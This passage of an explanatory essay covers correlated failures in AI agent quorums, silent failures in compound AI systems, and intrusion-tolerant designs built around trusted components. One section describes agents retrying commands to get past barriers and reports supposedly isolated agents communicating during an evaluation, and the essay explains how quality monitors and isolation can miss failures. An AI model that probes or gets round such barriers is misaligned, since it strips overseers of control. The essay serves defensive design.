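Adding two reviewers without changing the threshold doesn't help, because the three who use the cache can still approve the action by themselves. He and Yu prove that this holds in general, and that a quorum of any size can depend on a single cause. Raising the threshold to five helps in this example, but it also means that fewer mistaken rejections are enough to block a necessary change.

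The result depends on how far back the engineer traces the data. Two agents that use different monitoring services still share a single source if both services read the same database. Finding a shared source can lower the measure but never raise it, so an incomplete map of the sources can make a quorum look safer than it is.

Three models from three companies can still fail from one cause if they all read the same corrupted data. He and Yu recommend evidence that arrives by separate routes, such as network traffic, a server's own status messages and the database's record of transactions. In one of their examples, which counts only faults in the evidence, three copies of a single model with separate evidence do better than three different models with shared evidence. If the engineer adds a weakness in the model to the list of possible causes, the three copies can also fail from one cause.

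The proofs follow directly from the definitions, and He and Yu support them with calculations and simulated faults. This work shows that large quorums can be fragile, but it doesn't measure how often real agents approve harmful actions because of shared data. The measure also counts causes without accounting for how likely each one is. Three independent sources that are each wrong once in 50 decisions will all be wrong together about once in 125,000. A single source that is wrong once in a million decisions would be safer, even though it scores 1 instead of 3.

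### Failures that spread between components

Wrong information also moves from one kind of component to another. A compound AI system combines a language model with other parts, such as a search tool, a database and a program that assigns tasks. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports.

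At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new model for turning text into numbers, but the software that processed users' questions kept using the old one. Questions and documents no longer matched properly. The search tool still returned its usual number of documents, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

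In 51 per cent of the incidents, a system kept producing wrong outputs while passing its health checks. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34 per cent of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others.

These percentages describe the incidents collected, not AI systems in general. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with at least two interacting components and a documented cause, so it isn't surprising that so many involved the boundaries between components. The collection covered few companies, and most open-source cases came from two families of software. The two researchers who classified the incidents reached high agreement only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

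At least one incident also can't have happened quite as described. Paul and Nandy attribute it to a threshold changing from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between Python and TypeScript. Both languages normally store the two values as the same number, so the difference couldn't have made an equality check fail.

The figures for protective measures come from an experiment on one test system with six components. Paul and Nandy injected 23 kinds of fault, one for each type of failure in their classification, and ran each case 100 times with and without each measure:

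| Measure | What it does | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and sends a prepared response instead | A fault reached 3.8 components on average | 0.4 components, a reduction of 89% |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits | A fault affected 78% of simultaneous requests | 28%, a reduction of 64% |

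The experiment is good evidence that familiar containment methods work for overload and visible failures. For example, a slow tool limited to its own share of memory can't use up the memory the search tool needs. But this isolation doesn't stop an irrelevant document from reaching the language model, because the search tool is meant to pass documents to the model.

A circuit breaker has a related weakness, because it needs a signal that something has failed and most AI failures produce a normal-looking response. Paul and Nandy therefore want breakers to monitor the quality of the content as well as error messages. Containment then depends on how many failures the quality check catches. In their experiment, quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of the silent failures. That share could be lower for faults that nobody has classified yet, because they chose both the faults and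 the measures from the same set of incidents.

### Agents that act on the barriers

An agent with tools may try another command when a barrier blocks it, unlike a short circuit blocked by an insulator. The agent's job may even include changing the settings that keep parts of a system separate. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another during an OpenAI evaluation.

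This changes the calculation behind a barrier. If a random fault gets through once in 10,000 occasions, and such faults are rare, the barrier may be good enough. If an agent makes 10,000 different attempts, each with an independent chance of one in 10,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that learns from its failed attempts could do better. Even without hostile intentions, it may try to get past the barrier to finish its task.

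Security researchers can reply that they have long designed systems to keep working correctly after an attacker has taken control of some of their parts, a practice called intrusion tolerance. The designer assumes that the attacker may make those parts send false information, coordinate their actions and time them to do the most damage. Esteves-Veríssimo describes more than two decades of such work and applies it to AI, labelling inadequate machine learning an "adversary" in a slide about a car that failed to recognise a camel.

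He considers it infeasible to remove every defect from a large system, so his designs combine diverse copies, Byzantine agreement and rejuvenation (regularly restarting each copy from a clean state). Beneath these, he places small components built and verified to be trustworthy. In one design, a simple hardware voter controls changes to access rights, so a single compromised copy of the system software can't give itself more rights.

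The reply is correct about intelligent adversaries, but some of the methods also assume that an attacker has to defeat the copies one by one. That assumption is doubtful if all the suspect components use the same model:

| Assumption of intrusion tolerance | Does it hold for agents that share one model? |
|---|---|
| A compromised component may do anything | Yes. The design doesn't depend on why the component misbehaves. |
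| At most f components are compromised at once | No. One misleading input or one weakness in the weights can affect them all. |
| Keeping components apart prevents them from acting together | Only partly. Copies that receive the same input may choose the same harmful action without communicating. |
| Restarting a component removes the compromise | Only partly. It can clear a false instruction from the agent's working text, but it reloads the same weights. |
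| A small trusted component remains outside the attacker's control | Yes, if it is conventional code and the agents have no means of changing it. |

Esteves-Veríssimo accepts the main limitation, that machine-learning systems built from similar components can't give strong guarantees. Using different models would help with the second assumption, but it is unclear how much, because separately trained networks share errors and an attack on one often works on others. Running the same model on different types of controller protects only against faults in the controllers.

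The trusted component is therefore the most useful part of the reply. The electricity company could keep its passwords, access rules and activity logs in a conventional program that the agents can't modify. An agent would request each change, and the program would either carry it out or reject it. Even if the agents all shared the same weakness, or coordinated their requests, they wouldn't gain any right that the program withholds.

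To preserve this protection, the company has to give up the convenience of letting the agents update the program that restrains them, approve their own exceptions or administer the network that separates them. Even then, if the agents have permission to restart servers and all misdiagnose the same alarm, the program will allow every restart.
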